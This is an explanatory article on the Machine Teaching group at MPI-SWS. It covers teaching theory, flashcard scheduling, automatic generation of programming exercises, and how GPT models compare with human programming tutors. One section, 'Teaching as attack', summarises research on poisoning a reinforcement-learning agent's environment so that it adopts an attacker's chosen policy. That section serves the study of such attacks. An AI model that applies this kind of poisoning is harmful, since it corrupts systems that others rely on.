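# Adish Singla's Machine Teaching Group at MPI-SWS: Teaching Algorithms, Programming Exercises and AI Tutors

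## What is machine teaching, and what has the group found out about it?

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the examples, tasks or feedback that bring a given learner to a known goal with the least teaching effort. The learner may be a person or an algorithm. The Machine Teaching group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, works on the mathematics of this problem and applies it mainly to people learning to program.

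Adish Singla, who leads the group, joined MPI-SWS from ETH Zurich on 1 October 2017, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Adish Singla to join MPI-SWS as tenure-track faculty*. The group's publication list on the MPI-SWS website includes many papers on teaching theory up to 2019. Its first paper on generating exercises for block-based programming, in which beginners join visual blocks instead of typing code, often to steer a character through a maze, appears in 2020. In January 2022 Singla won a European Research Council Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros over five years for a project called TOPS. The project is about automated help for people solving open-ended problems such as programming tasks, according to MPI-SWS's *News 2022* (2022). Since 2023 the group has also worked with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to generate text and code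 in reply to a prompt.

### Learning and teaching compared

A machine-teaching algorithm starts with a rule and finds the data that would best lead a particular learner to it, which is the reverse of machine learning, where an algorithm finds a rule from data. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can already tell igneous rock from sedimentary. She cannot transfer the boundary between them directly into a student's mind, so she has to choose rock samples to show the student.

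To choose good examples, the teacher needs a learner model, which describes how the learner changes in response to what it is shown. The teacher's problem has two layers. In the inner one, the learner turns a set of examples into a rule. In the outer one, the teacher searches all possible sets of examples for the one that minimizes the sum of the distance between the learner's rule and the target and a penalty for the examples, which may reflect their number or the effort they demand of a student. Even simple versions of this search are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that solves every case.

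Some cases are easy, though, and one of them shows how many examples a teacher can save. Suppose 1,000 points lie in a row, and a rule labels every point before some cut negative and every point after it positive. A learner who sees random labelled points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the cut to within a thousandth of the row. A learner who can choose which points to ask about needs about ten. It asks about the middle point, discards the half that cannot contain the cut, and repeats, and ten halvings are enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A teacher who knows the cut needs only two examples, the last negative point and the first positive one, however many points there are.

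The teaching dimension generalises that count. Each rule in a class has a smallest set of labelled examples that fits it and no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. For rules that cut a row in two, it is 2.

The teaching dimension can also be surprisingly large. Singla (2019), in *Seminar on Machine Teaching*, uses a class of five rules on four points, where each rule marks at most one point as positive. The teacher can teach any rule that has a positive point by showing just that point. The rule that marks no point as positive needs all four, because any point left out might still be positive. So the teaching dimension is 4, and with 1,000 points it would be 1,000.

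This class is among the easiest to learn by the usual measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Here it is 1, since no rule makes two points positive at once. The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs. The class still takes many examples to teach because the classical definition assumes a learner that doesn't favor any of the remaining rules over the others.

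### Learners with preferences

If the learner instead believes "nothing is positive" until an example contradicts it, any one negative example is enough to teach that rule. The most examples needed for any rule in the class then drops from 4 to 1.

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) turned this idea into a general framework. The learner starts with a current rule. After each labelled example from the teacher, it discards every rule the example contradicts, moves to the remaining rule it prefers most, and reports that rule to the teacher. Teaching stops when the learner reaches the target rule. A preference function scores the rules, and the framework's results come from varying what the score may depend on.

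If every rule has the same score, the framework reduces to the classical teaching dimension. A fixed ranking of the rules gives the recursive teaching dimension, an established measure for cooperative learners. If the ranking can also depend on which rules still fit the examples, the framework gives non-clashing teaching, in which no two rules may each fit the examples chosen for the other. Non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples of any known model in which the teacher gives all the examples at once and does not collude with the learner.

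A teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing beforehand that the seventeenth point stands for the seventeenth rule, and so on, so that one example would be enough to teach any rule. To exclude such codes, Mansouri and colleagues require a learner who has settled on a single preferred rule to keep it as long as further examples agree with it.

Their main new result concerns preferences that depend on both the surviving rules and the learner's current one. For any finite class of VC dimension d, they construct a preference function of this kind under which d examples are enough. They split the class into groups, each with a lower VC dimension than the whole, and set the preferences so that one example sends the learner into the right group. They then split that group the same way, and after at most d steps only the target rule is left. When the teacher gives all the examples at once, the best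 general bound the paper cites grows with the square of d.

Some of this gain may come from the teacher and learner sharing a code rather than from teaching. In one of the paper's own examples, with ten rules on five points, an indifferent learner needs three examples in the worst case, a non-clashing one needs two, and a learner with the richest family of preferences needs only one. Five points with two labels each make exactly ten possible examples, and the paper's solution assigns a different one to each rule. That is uncomfortably close to a codebook, even though it passes the formal test for collusion. Mansouri and colleagues say that collusion in step-by-step teaching is not well understood. They also show that some classes still require many examples. For the class of all possible labellings of d points, the number needed is at least of the order of d/log d.

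It is still not known whether non-clashing teaching can ever need more examples than the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, settled the question for one family of rules, built from networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. A related conjecture is that a few examples from a labelled sample are always enough to recover all of its labels. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, report that a Google AI system proved the polynomial form of this conjecture in November 2026.

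Singla's own recent contribution is about contrastive examples, typically pairs of similar items with different labels. Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, studied a learner who asks for the label of one item and receives a second, helpful item along with the answer. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, work out how many questions the second item can save. If it is always the nearest point with the opposite label, the learner needs one question instead of ten on the row of 1,000 points, because the nearest opposite point sits right at the cut. But if the second item may be any opposite-label point within a distance the learner picks, a learner looking for a cut on a continuous line needs about as many questions as it would without help. The results also assume that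 the learner knows exactly how the second item is chosen. According to the paper, this assumption is often too strong in practice, though it is realistic when the same designer builds both the learner and the system that chooses the examples.

### A learner who forgets

Unlike people, the learners described so far never forget anything. The group's most direct test of its theory on people was about memory. In *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (NeurIPS 2019), Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018) ask in what order to show a set of flashcards when time is short.

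Language courses had used rules of thumb to schedule repetitions for decades. In his lecture slides *Machine Teaching*, Singla (2019) points to the Pimsleur method of 1967, which lengthens the gaps between repetitions on a fixed schedule, regardless of the learner's answers. The Leitner system of 1972, which the language app Duolingo used at its launch, responds to those answers, but nobody had shown how close its schedule comes to the best one.

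Hunziker and colleagues start from an existing model of memory in which each card has a half-life, the number of turns after which the chance of recalling it has fallen to one half. If Δ turns have passed since the card last appeared, then

recall = 2^(−Δ/h), with half-life h = 2^(a·r + b·w + c).

Here r and w count the learner's right and wrong answers on that card so far, a and b set how much each kind of answer strengthens the memory, and c is an offset. Wrong answers also strengthen the memory, because the teacher reveals the correct answer each time. In the paper, a difficult card has a = 3, b = 1.5 and c = 0. One right answer gives a half-life of 8 turns, so the chance of recall is 0.92 on the next turn and 0.5 after eight. A second right answer raises the half-life to 64 turns. If the first answer is wrong instead, the half-life is about 2.8 turns and the chance of recall on the next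 turn is 0.78.

The teacher tries to maximize average recall across all cards over the whole session. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm greedily picks one card at a time. For each card, it calculates how much average recall would rise after a correct answer and after a wrong one, and weights the two by their current probabilities. It shows the card with the largest expected rise, records the answer and repeats the process. The algorithm also accounts for how long the refreshed memory will last, so it doesn't always show the card the learner is most likely to have forgotten.

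Greedy methods can go badly wrong, and the paper bounds by how much. The greedy schedule achieves at least

(1/ω) · (1 − e^(−γω))

of the best possible average. The number γ compares the gain from showing a card now with the gain from showing it later, and it is low when waiting would have paid off. The number ω measures how much of the value of the early cards is lost through what follows them. With both at 1 the guarantee is about 63 per cent of the best possible; with γ at one half it is 39 per cent. A second theorem promises a nearly perfect schedule, but only if memory is strong enough for the number of cards and turns, and only if right and wrong answers strengthen it equally. The authors' settings for real users do not meet that last condition, so the case for the method with people rests on the experiments.

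The two experiments used participants from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 80 people learned German words; in the other, 320 people learned to name animal species from pictures. Everyone had 15 cards and 40 turns, with a quiz before and after. The experimenters compared the greedy schedule with three others: showing the card with the lowest predicted recall, going through the cards in a fixed cycle, and picking cards at random. The table gives the average gain from the first quiz to the second, as a share of the cards. The figures for rare species come from Singla's slides.

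| Schedule | German words | All species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.766 |
| Lowest predicted recall | 0.487 | 0.411 | 0.668 |
| Fixed cycle | 0.462 | 0.390 | 0.601 |
| Random | 0.467 | 0.251 | 0.396 |

The greedy schedule had the best result in every column. Its lead over the lowest-recall schedule could be due to chance for German words (p = 0.065), while the same comparison for species gave p = 0.0017. Both p-values are probably too low, because the analysis treats each pairing of a person with a card as a separate observation, and fifteen answers from one person are hardly independent. The schedules differed little on common species, which many participants could already name.

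Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to real courses. The sessions lasted 25 minutes, with the second quiz at the end, so the study did not measure what anyone remembered a week later. The experimenters also set the memory parameters by hand instead of estimating them for each person. The schedule still did well, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a rough learner model can be good enough for flashcards.

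### Teaching as attack

The mathematics of machine teaching also applies to attacks. Like a teacher, an attacker who tampers with training data has a target and a model of the learner, and tries to keep the risk of detection low. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies such an attack on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy, or choice of action for every situation, and looks for the smallest change to the environment that makes this policy the best by a set margin. Comparing the target policy with every alternative is impractical, since 10 situations and 4 actions already give over a million policies. The paper proves that it is enough to check the alternatives that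 differ in a single situation, which in this example number 30. If the attacker can change the rewards, the attack always has a solution, and standard optimisation methods find it. Attacking by changing how the environment responds to actions is harder and sometimes impossible. The attacker needs to know only that the agent learns well, not which algorithm it uses, but the analysis assumes that the attacker knows the original environment in full.

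### When the learner model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only as far as the learner model fits the actual learner. Zhu and colleagues give a small example of a mismatch. A teacher wants an algorithm to learn that a line through the origin has slope 1. The teacher knows that the algorithm shrinks its estimates towards zero, so it compensates by showing a point on a line of slope 2. If the algorithm shrinks its estimate as much as the teacher expects, it learns a slope of exactly 1. If its shrinkage setting is 2 instead of the 1 the teacher assumed, it learns a slope of two thirds. The lesson is optimal only for the learner the teacher assumed, and the teacher can't discover the error without testing the actual learner.

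A teacher can mix questions with examples and use the answers to refine its model of the student. A class is harder to teach because every student gets the same examples, and in general no single set is perfect for all of them.

The approach is harder to apply to programming. A flashcard answer is right or wrong, and three numbers per card describe the learner's memory of it. A programming task, as MPI-SWS notes in its account of TOPS, can have many solutions of varying quality, no set procedure for finding one, and steps that depend on each other, so it is much less clear how to model the learner. The grant proposal treated the student as a reinforcement-learning agent who improves with an automated teacher's help, according to *Machine-assisted teaching for problem-solving skills*, the EU's record of the project on CORDIS. In its later work on hints, the group instead had a language model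 play the student.

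## How can software write a programming exercise for a particular student?

Millions of students have tried the Classic Maze course on the teaching site Code.org, which has 20 block-based puzzles about steering a character to a goal. Tutors write the puzzles by hand, so a student who fails one and gets help with it has nothing similar to practise on afterwards. The student needs a puzzle that calls for the same idea but looks different.

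In *Synthesizing Tasks for Block-based Programming* (2020), Ahmed, Christakis and colleagues developed the group's first method for task synthesis, the automatic generation of new exercises. Each puzzle has a maze, a set of permitted blocks and a limit on how many the solution may use. The method starts from an existing puzzle and its solution. The new puzzle must permit the same blocks, and its block limit must be within two of the original's. Its solution must nest loops and conditions in the same way, and its maze must differ from the original by a set margin.

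### Changing the program instead of the maze

Slightly altering an existing maze may not produce a similar exercise, because a small change in the grid can change the solution completely. For example, a short loop solves a maze whose path repeats a regular pattern, but that loop can fail if the goal moves one cell off the pattern. Ahmed and colleagues tried such changes on Maze 12 of the course, moving the character or the goal by at most two cells. Of the 20 new puzzles, 14 had solutions with a very different structure from the original's.

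Their method therefore changes the solution first and then builds a maze to fit it. The solution to Maze 16, for example, has four blocks: a loop that runs until the character reaches the goal and, inside the loop, a move, a test for a path to the left, and a left turn if there is one. The algorithm reduces this to a sketch that keeps the loop and the test but leaves the actions and the test's direction blank.

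Rules then restrict how the blanks may be filled. The program may grow by at most two blocks. The test may look for a path to the right instead of the left, but then the character must turn right before it moves. A left turn directly followed by a right turn is ruled out because the two cancel, and so are three left turns in a row, because one right turn does the same. A constraint solver, a program that finds every way of filling the blanks within the rules, produced 66 programs for Maze 16 in 0.8 seconds. The size limit alone would have allowed 2,997. One of the 66 was this:

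```
move
turn left
repeat until goal:
    move
    if there is a path to the right:
        turn right
```

### Building a maze that the program solves

The second stage uses symbolic execution, which here means running the program on a grid whose cells are still undecided. Whenever the program reaches a test, such as whether there is a path to the right, the algorithm picks the answer and fills in the cells to match.

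Suppose the character starts in the second row from the top of the grid, facing right. The first two blocks move it one cell and turn it to face upwards, and the loop then moves it into the top row. Here the program tests for a path to the right. If the algorithm picks "no" and puts the goal somewhere else, the next move takes the character off the grid. If it picks "yes" and puts the goal on the character's current cell, the puzzle is trivial, because "move, turn left, move" solves it. A better choice is "yes" with the goal further on. The character then walks along the top row, and the algorithm picks "no" at the next two cells and "yes" at the third, which sends the character down to the goal. With S for the start, G for the goal, dots for open cells and # for walls, the maze looks like this:

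```
#  .  .  .  .
S  .  #  #  G
```

Written out step by step, the route takes nine blocks, six for moves and three for turns. The limit is six blocks, so the student has to use the loop. The student also needs the condition, because the shortest program with a loop but no condition has seven blocks.

A program like this one can produce over 40 million different mazes, even with only 20 starting positions and at most 20 rounds of the loop. To find good ones, the algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search. It tries a sequence of answers, scores the resulting maze, and spends more of its later tries on choices that have scored well so far. The score is the average of three numbers: whether every block runs at least once, how different the maze looks from the original, and a measure of quality. For a maze puzzle on a ten-by-ten grid, the quality measure is

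quality = ¼ · (moves/20 + turns/10 + straights/5 + long straights/3.3),

where a straight is a run of at least three moves and a long straight a run of at least five. The maze above has six moves, three turns and one straight, which gives ¼ · (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. That is exactly the minimum the authors set for programs with this kind of loop. The algorithm also rejects any maze in which the character crashes, or which a plain list of actions shorter than the program would solve.

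From ten existing puzzles, six of them from the maze course, the method made about 18,000 new ones. The harder ones took nearly six minutes each. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 new puzzles for each original by hand. For Maze 16, every solution had the intended structure in 98 per cent of the new puzzles. But the block limit was often higher than necessary. Only 27 per cent of the puzzles had no solution shorter than the limit, and for Maze 18 only 7 per cent did.

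Ahmed and colleagues then tested the puzzles on 741 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one of four original puzzles with its solution, had ten tries at a second puzzle, and rated how different the two looked, from 1 (the same) to 4 (very different).

| Source of the second puzzle | People | Solved it | Average time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same puzzle again | 96 | 94% | 89 s | 1.07 |
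| Written by an expert | 170 | 90% | 121 s | 2.90 |
| Altered maze | 278 | 68% | 219 s | 2.17 |
| Altered program | 197 | 89% | 144 s | 2.63 |

People solved the synthesized puzzles about as often as the expert's (p = 0.83) and far more often than those made by altering the maze. The expert's puzzles looked somewhat less like the original, partly because they included distracting side paths. The solve rates are good evidence that the method preserves the original's difficulty, but weaker evidence that the puzzles teach, since everyone had just seen a worked solution and nobody took a test later.

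### Quizzes for a student who is stuck

The 2020 algorithm gives the same puzzles to every student who fails Maze 16, whatever they tried. *Adaptive Scaffolding in Block-Based Programming via Synthesizing New Tasks as Pop Quizzes* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2023; first presented at a conference in 2022) describes a system that starts from the student's own failed program. It interrupts the puzzle with a smaller one and shows a program that solves the smaller puzzle but has one block missing. The student picks the missing block from a list and then returns to the original puzzle.

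To choose the quiz's topic, the algorithm reduces both the student's program and the correct solution to sketches. It cuts off the solution's sketch at each level of nesting to get a few simpler ones, then picks the one closest to what the student has written, with ties going to the one closest to the full solution. In one of the paper's examples, the solution needs a loop with conditions inside it and the student has used neither, so the quiz introduces only the loop. The algorithm then shortens the correct solution to fit the chosen sketch, alters it with the 2020 method so that it doesn't give the answer away, and builds a maze for it.

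The alteration was necessary to hide the solution well. Two researchers rated the quizzes on this from 1 to 3. The full method averaged 2.9, and a version that only shortened the solution averaged 1.5.

In the user study, 575 American adults without expertise in block-based programming had ten tries at one of two puzzles. About 77 per cent failed. The system randomly gave each of these people a quiz, a conventional hint that changed their program to bring it closer to a solution, or no help, and then let them have ten more tries. After a quiz, 12.8 per cent (19 people) solved the puzzle, compared with 8.2 per cent (12 people) after a hint and 4.6 per cent (7 people) with no help. The quiz's advantage over no help is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but its advantage over the hint could easily be (p = 0.19). Still, the quiz did at least as well as a hint that reveals part of the answer, which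 is encouraging for a method meant to let students work out the solution themselves.

### Learning to build puzzles faster

Six minutes is too long for a stuck student to wait for a new puzzle. *Neural Task Synthesis for Visual Programming* (Pădurean, Tzannetos and Singla, 2023) keeps the two stages of the 2020 method but trains a neural network to guide each one. The first network learns from example programs how to fill in a sketch one block at a time, while a conventional program blocks any choice that would break the rules of the language. The second network picks the answers during symbolic execution and is trained by reinforcement learning, with the quality score of the finished maze as its reward. Tree search starts from scratch for every maze, but the network reuses what it learned in training, and it stayed fast even on a difficult program that slowed tree search down.

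Singla's group tested the system on ten specifications based on real puzzles, with three runs each. A puzzle passed if it was solvable, if every solution was at least as complex as the specification required, and if each loop and condition ran at least twice. The trained system passed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the same system with random choices instead of networks, and 43 per cent for GPT-4, even with a person pointing out its mistakes. GPT-4's main problem was keeping the program and maze consistent, and only a third of its programs solved the mazes it had drawn for them. The GPT-4 results come from a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones. The study involved no learners.

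*Task Synthesis for Elementary Visual Programming in XLogoOnline Environment* (2024) describes a later system that generates exercises from a puzzle and its solution, and also lets the user set the difficulty. The researchers put its exercises on XLogoOnline, a platform that tens of thousands of students use every year.

### Python exercises written by language models

The method used to construct a maze puzzle guarantees that it has a solution. A Python exercise has a plain-language description and hidden tests for the student's program, and when an LLM writes both, the tests may not match the description. The group's 2023 comparison had already found that GPT-4 was much worse than human tutors at writing debugging exercises.

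Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents*, deal with this by checking each exercise before a student sees it. The user of their system, PyTaskSyn, chooses a theme and a few programming concepts. The exercise then goes through three steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to act as an expert, writes a description, tests and a solution. The system runs the solution and discards the exercise if any test fails.
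2. GPT-4o, now prompted to act as a tutor, writes its own solution. This must pass every test, and the tests must exercise every line of it. The model also judges whether the exercise fits the theme and really requires all the concepts.
3. Twenty simulated students try to solve the exercise from the description alone. They run on a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, and at least half of them must pass the tests.

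If an exercise fails, the system starts again with a new one. After ten failures it delivers nothing.

Two human experts evaluated 250 exercises for 25 combinations of theme and concepts. They first solved each exercise, then assessed whether the tests were correct and thorough, whether the exercise fitted the request, and whether the description contained enough information. They rated only 29 per cent of the unchecked exercises as good. Of the exercises PyTaskSyn delivered, 87.3 per cent were good (its precision), and it delivered an exercise for 84.0 per cent of requests (its coverage). None of the simpler alternatives exceeded 60 per cent precision, including one in which an LLM read the exercise and judged it. The table shows the experts' average scores on each criterion, from 0 to 1, for the exercises that passed each kind of check.

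| Check | Correct tests | Fits the request | Clear description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| First solution passes the tests | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| LLM verdict | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Simulated tutor only | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Simulated students only | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| All of PyTaskSyn | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Bad tests were the most common fault, and running the model's own solution caught many of them. The simulated tutor caught more, and the simulated students were best at catching unclear descriptions. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. In Yeltekin's *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote 60 short questions about Python programs, and only four needed revision.

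An exercise from PyTaskSyn cost 13 cents and took 1.3 minutes to make, while a human expert took 25 minutes. Ten tutors and graduate students compared the two kinds without knowing which was which, and found them about equally clear and relevant. They solved all of PyTaskSyn's exercises but only 84 per cent of the expert's, which they also rated as harder. PyTaskSyn's exercises may be easier partly because its filter removes any that most of the simulated students can't solve. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether changing that threshold changes the difficulty.

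### What the checks miss

PyTaskSyn checks exercises one at a time, so it can't detect when a student repeatedly gets the same one. In *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla asked a model for 50 exercises on one theme and concept and got the equivalent of about 8 distinct good ones. They got about 12 by having the model first list unusual ideas about the theme, ignoring the programming concept, and then turn one of them into an exercise.

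The simulated students also don't reliably show where a beginner will go wrong. Their prompt describes them only as taking a Python course, so they show whether an exercise's description is complete enough for a fairly capable reader. Real beginners often have specific false beliefs. Some think that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and", and so expect an error where there is none. Yeltekin gave 13 models descriptions of such beliefs and asked them to answer as a student who held them. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the answer implied by the belief in 97 per cent of cases. Qwen3-coder, a smaller model specialised in code, did so in 45 per cent of cases and otherwise mostly gave the correct answer. A large model can therefore imitate a misconception when its prompt describes one, but PyTaskSyn's prompts for simulated students don't include any. PyTaskSyn also doesn't use the real student's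 earlier programs, as the pop quizzes do.

Checking an exercise cannot show that students learn more from it. That would take a trial in which some students practise on generated exercises, others on ordinary ones, and both groups later sit the same test. The ten people who tried PyTaskSyn had nearly seven years of Python experience on average, so they had little to learn from beginners' exercises. The pop-quiz experiment came closer, because it measured whether people could do something they had just failed to do, but it tested them on the same puzzle in the same session.

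## How did ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare with human tutors?

In 2023 the group tested language models on six tasks that tutors do for beginners in Python. *Generative AI for Programming Education* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) compared two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (based on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, with two people with experience tutoring introductory programming. The group presented the results as a poster at ICER, a conference on computing education research.

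The researchers chose five standard exercises: finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, listing the Fibonacci numbers up to n, counting a number's divisors that are multiples of 3, checking whether a string is a palindrome, and merging two strings by alternating their letters. For each exercise, they took five buggy programs that different users had submitted to the practice site GeeksforGeeks. The 25 programs were 4 to 31 lines long, and their bugs ranged from a wrongly indented line to a misunderstood problem description.

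Each model gave one answer per program for each job. The tutors worked from the same instructions and could also use a debugger or look things up. The two tutors then evaluated all the models' answers and each other's. Automated tests checked whether repaired and completed programs worked. The table gives the percentage of answers that met all the criteria for the job. For grading, it gives the percentage of programs on which the points matched the evaluator's exactly.

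| Job | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 68 | 88 | 100 |
| Give a hint | 18 | 66 | 92 |
| Grade the program | 10 | 16 | 52 |
| Complete a half-written program | 38 | 64 | 82 |
| Explain a line of a correct program | 72 | 84 | 92 |
| Write a simpler exercise with the same bug | 10 | 22 | 74 |

On every task, GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT but worse than the human tutors. The gap between GPT-4 and the tutors ranged from 8 points for explanations to 52 points for debugging exercises.

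### What counts as a good hint

A hint had to pass four yes-or-no tests. It had to be correct, contain information that helps the student fix a bug, leave the student to work out the fix, and be easy to understand. In the table, a hint counts only if the explanation of the bug behind it is also correct. Without that requirement, GPT-4's score rises from 66 to 70.

GPT-4's main difficulty was diagnosing errors. Its hints were easy to understand 96 per cent of the time but correct only 74 per cent of the time, and nearly all the correct ones also met the other quality criteria. The incorrect hints are a problem for beginners, who can't tell from the wording that a hint is wrong.

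One of the student programs shows how this happened. It should return 1 if the string S is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions, and 0 if it is not:

```
if len(S) % 2 != 0:
    return 0
for i in range(len(S)):
    if S[i] != S[-i - 1]:
        return 0
return 1
```

The only bug is in the first two lines, which reject every string of odd length, including "aba". The loop is fine. In Python, S[-1] is the last character and S[-2] is the one before it, so the loop compares the first character with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. It makes each comparison twice, which is wasteful but harmless.

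GPT-4 found the real bug but also reported one that didn't exist. Its hint told the student to reconsider how the program compares mirrored positions as well, and its explanation was that −i − 1 becomes positive once i reaches the middle of the string. That can't happen, because i starts at 0 and only grows, so −i − 1 is always negative. A student who trusted the hint would start changing code that worked. ChatGPT's explanation was that the first line should have tested for even length, but that change would make the program reject "abba" instead of "aba". The tutor pointed out that a string of odd length can also be a palindrome, and gave "aba" as an example.

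### Finding the bug, and leaving the rest alone

GPT-4 could solve all five exercises itself, but it had trouble working out what someone else's incorrect program does. It did worst on the two tasks that depend most on this.

GPT-4 did worse than human tutors at grading programs. The grading scheme gave up to 100 points: 10 for the program's format, 15 each for its use of time and memory, and 30 each for correct results on ordinary inputs and on edge cases. GPT-4's total differed from the evaluator's by 23.5 points on average, while the two tutors differed from each other by 9. Most of the extra error came from the two criteria about correct results. For example, one Fibonacci program left out numbers at the beginning of the series in most tests. The tutor gave it 40 points and GPT-4 gave it 90. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 mentioned a failure at n = 0 and dismissed it because n is always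 at least 1, but it missed the failures on inputs that the exercise does allow.

The other task was writing a debugging exercise, which meant inventing a simpler problem and a program for it with the same kind of bug as the student's. GPT-4's new problems were usually sound (94 per cent) and simpler than the original (88 per cent), but only 40 per cent of its programs had a similar bug, compared with 92 per cent of the tutors'. For a student who had passed the wrong arguments to a recursive function, GPT-4 wrote a multiplication exercise whose supposedly buggy program had no bug. GPT-4 did much better at explaining a line of code, probably because the programs for that task were correct, so it didn't have to find a bug.

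GPT-4 also rewrote more of the students' programs than the tutors did, even though the prompt asked for as few changes as possible. Its repairs changed an average of 36.6 tokens, the words and symbols that make up a program, while the tutors' repairs changed 19. In one Fibonacci program, the loop ended too early for a few inputs. The tutor fixed it by changing N + 1 to N + 2. GPT-4's version also worked but changed 33 tokens. ChatGPT shortened the loop, which made the bug worse.

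The same thing happened with half-written programs. GPT-4's completed versions worked 92 per cent of the time, but only 72 per cent kept the context of the student's code, such as its variable names. ChatGPT kept it more often (86 per cent), though barely half of its programs worked. A beginner who gets back a largely new program has to understand it before finding out what was wrong with their own.

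### How far to trust the scores

Each of the 25 programs counts for four percentage points, so GPT-4's shortfall in program repair equals three programs. The programs came from only five exercises, and results differed between them. On the greatest common divisor exercise, GPT-4's hints scored slightly higher than the tutors'. All five exercises are popular and were probably in the models' training data, so scores might have been lower on less familiar ones.

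The human side of the comparison is also limited, with only two tutors, who could probably recognise each other's answers. The error margin the paper gives for GPT-4's hints implies that one evaluator approved 56 per cent of them and the other 76 per cent. The tutors gave exactly the same points to only 52 per cent of the programs, despite a detailed grading scheme. Where they disagreed, a model could match at most one of them, so even an ideal grader could not have averaged more than 76 per cent. GPT-4's 16 per cent is still poor, but it is closer to a realistic best score than it looks.

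No students judged the hints, and a later study suggests that students might have judged them differently. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same four tests to 139 GPT-4 hints that students in an online data science course had rated as helpful or unhelpful. Experts and students disagreed about 48 of them. In 37 of those cases, the experts approved a hint that the student had found unhelpful. Those 37 were more than a third of all the hints the experts approved.

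In ten of the 37 cases, the student seems to have wanted more detail than the rubric allows, and the experts may well have been right. In eight others, the hint didn't address the student's main concern. One student, for example, was wondering how to combine several spreadsheets and got a hint about a file path. Four hints added nothing to earlier ones. The researchers proposed adding four tests to the rubric, including whether a hint addresses the student's main concern and whether it adds anything new. Sixteen of the 37 hints had faults these tests were meant to catch, and all 16 failed the longer rubric. The researchers have not yet checked how many hints that students liked would also fail it. Only 34 students took part, but the result is a good reason to read the 2023 hint scores as experts' opinions, which can differ a lot from students'.

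### Mazes were harder than Python

The models did much worse on the block-based puzzles that the group had been generating since 2020. *Evaluating ChatGPT and GPT-4 for Visual Programming* (Singla, 2023) tested them on five mazes from the Code.org course and five puzzles from Karel, a similar system in which the character also picks up and puts down markers. The models received each grid as rows of symbols. The three tasks were to trace the character's path under a given program, solve a puzzle with the fewest possible blocks, and create a puzzle that a given program solves.

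GPT-4 scored 60 per cent for tracing, 40 per cent for solving and 20 per cent for drawing. ChatGPT scored 10 per cent on each. These scores are generous because Singla had each model answer five times and kept the best answer. One expert graded the answers, and no people took the test for comparison.

The details are worse than the totals suggest. GPT-4's trace for Maze 18 reached the goal only because the character walked through walls. ChatGPT's programs solved more puzzles than GPT-4's (five against three) because ChatGPT tended to write one complicated program that gets through many mazes but uses too many blocks. Neither model drew a puzzle that the given program solved. GPT-4 scored 20 per cent for two puzzles that the program would have solved after a few edits.

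A year later, in *Benchmarking Generative Models on Computational Thinking Tests in Elementary Visual Programming*, Pădurean and Singla (2024) compared newer models with schoolchildren. Their benchmark has 65 tasks: the 20 mazes of the Code.org course and 45 multiple-choice questions, such as which program solves a maze, from two school tests, ACE and CT-Test. The children's scores come from earlier studies. The average score covers grades 3 to 7 on the mazes and ACE, and grades 5 to 10 on CT-Test. The top-quarter score covers only grade 7 on the mazes and ACE, and grades 7 and 8 on CT-Test.

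| | Mazes | ACE | CT-Test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 with extra training | 50.0 | 57.8 | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| Average pupil | 74.1 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| Top quarter of pupils | 99.8 | 84.0 | 71.4 | 85.1 |

GPT-4o beat the average pupil on both multiple-choice tests but did far worse when it had to write the program itself. Even the multiple-choice scores overstate its ability. Always picking the most common answer would have scored 33 per cent, and two people who read GPT-4o's reasoning found it fully correct on only 29 per cent of the ACE questions and 40 per cent of the CT-Test questions.

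A small version of Meta's Llama 3 had solved none of the mazes. The researchers then trained it on about 112,000 synthetic tasks, many of which included a step-by-step trace of the correct program. After training, it solved half the mazes and matched GPT-4o overall. This suggests that the models could learn to solve such puzzles but had seen too little material of this kind.

### Which gaps have newer models closed?

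Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 Python comparison with newer models. The evidence on those models comes from tests of similar work, and it varies by task.

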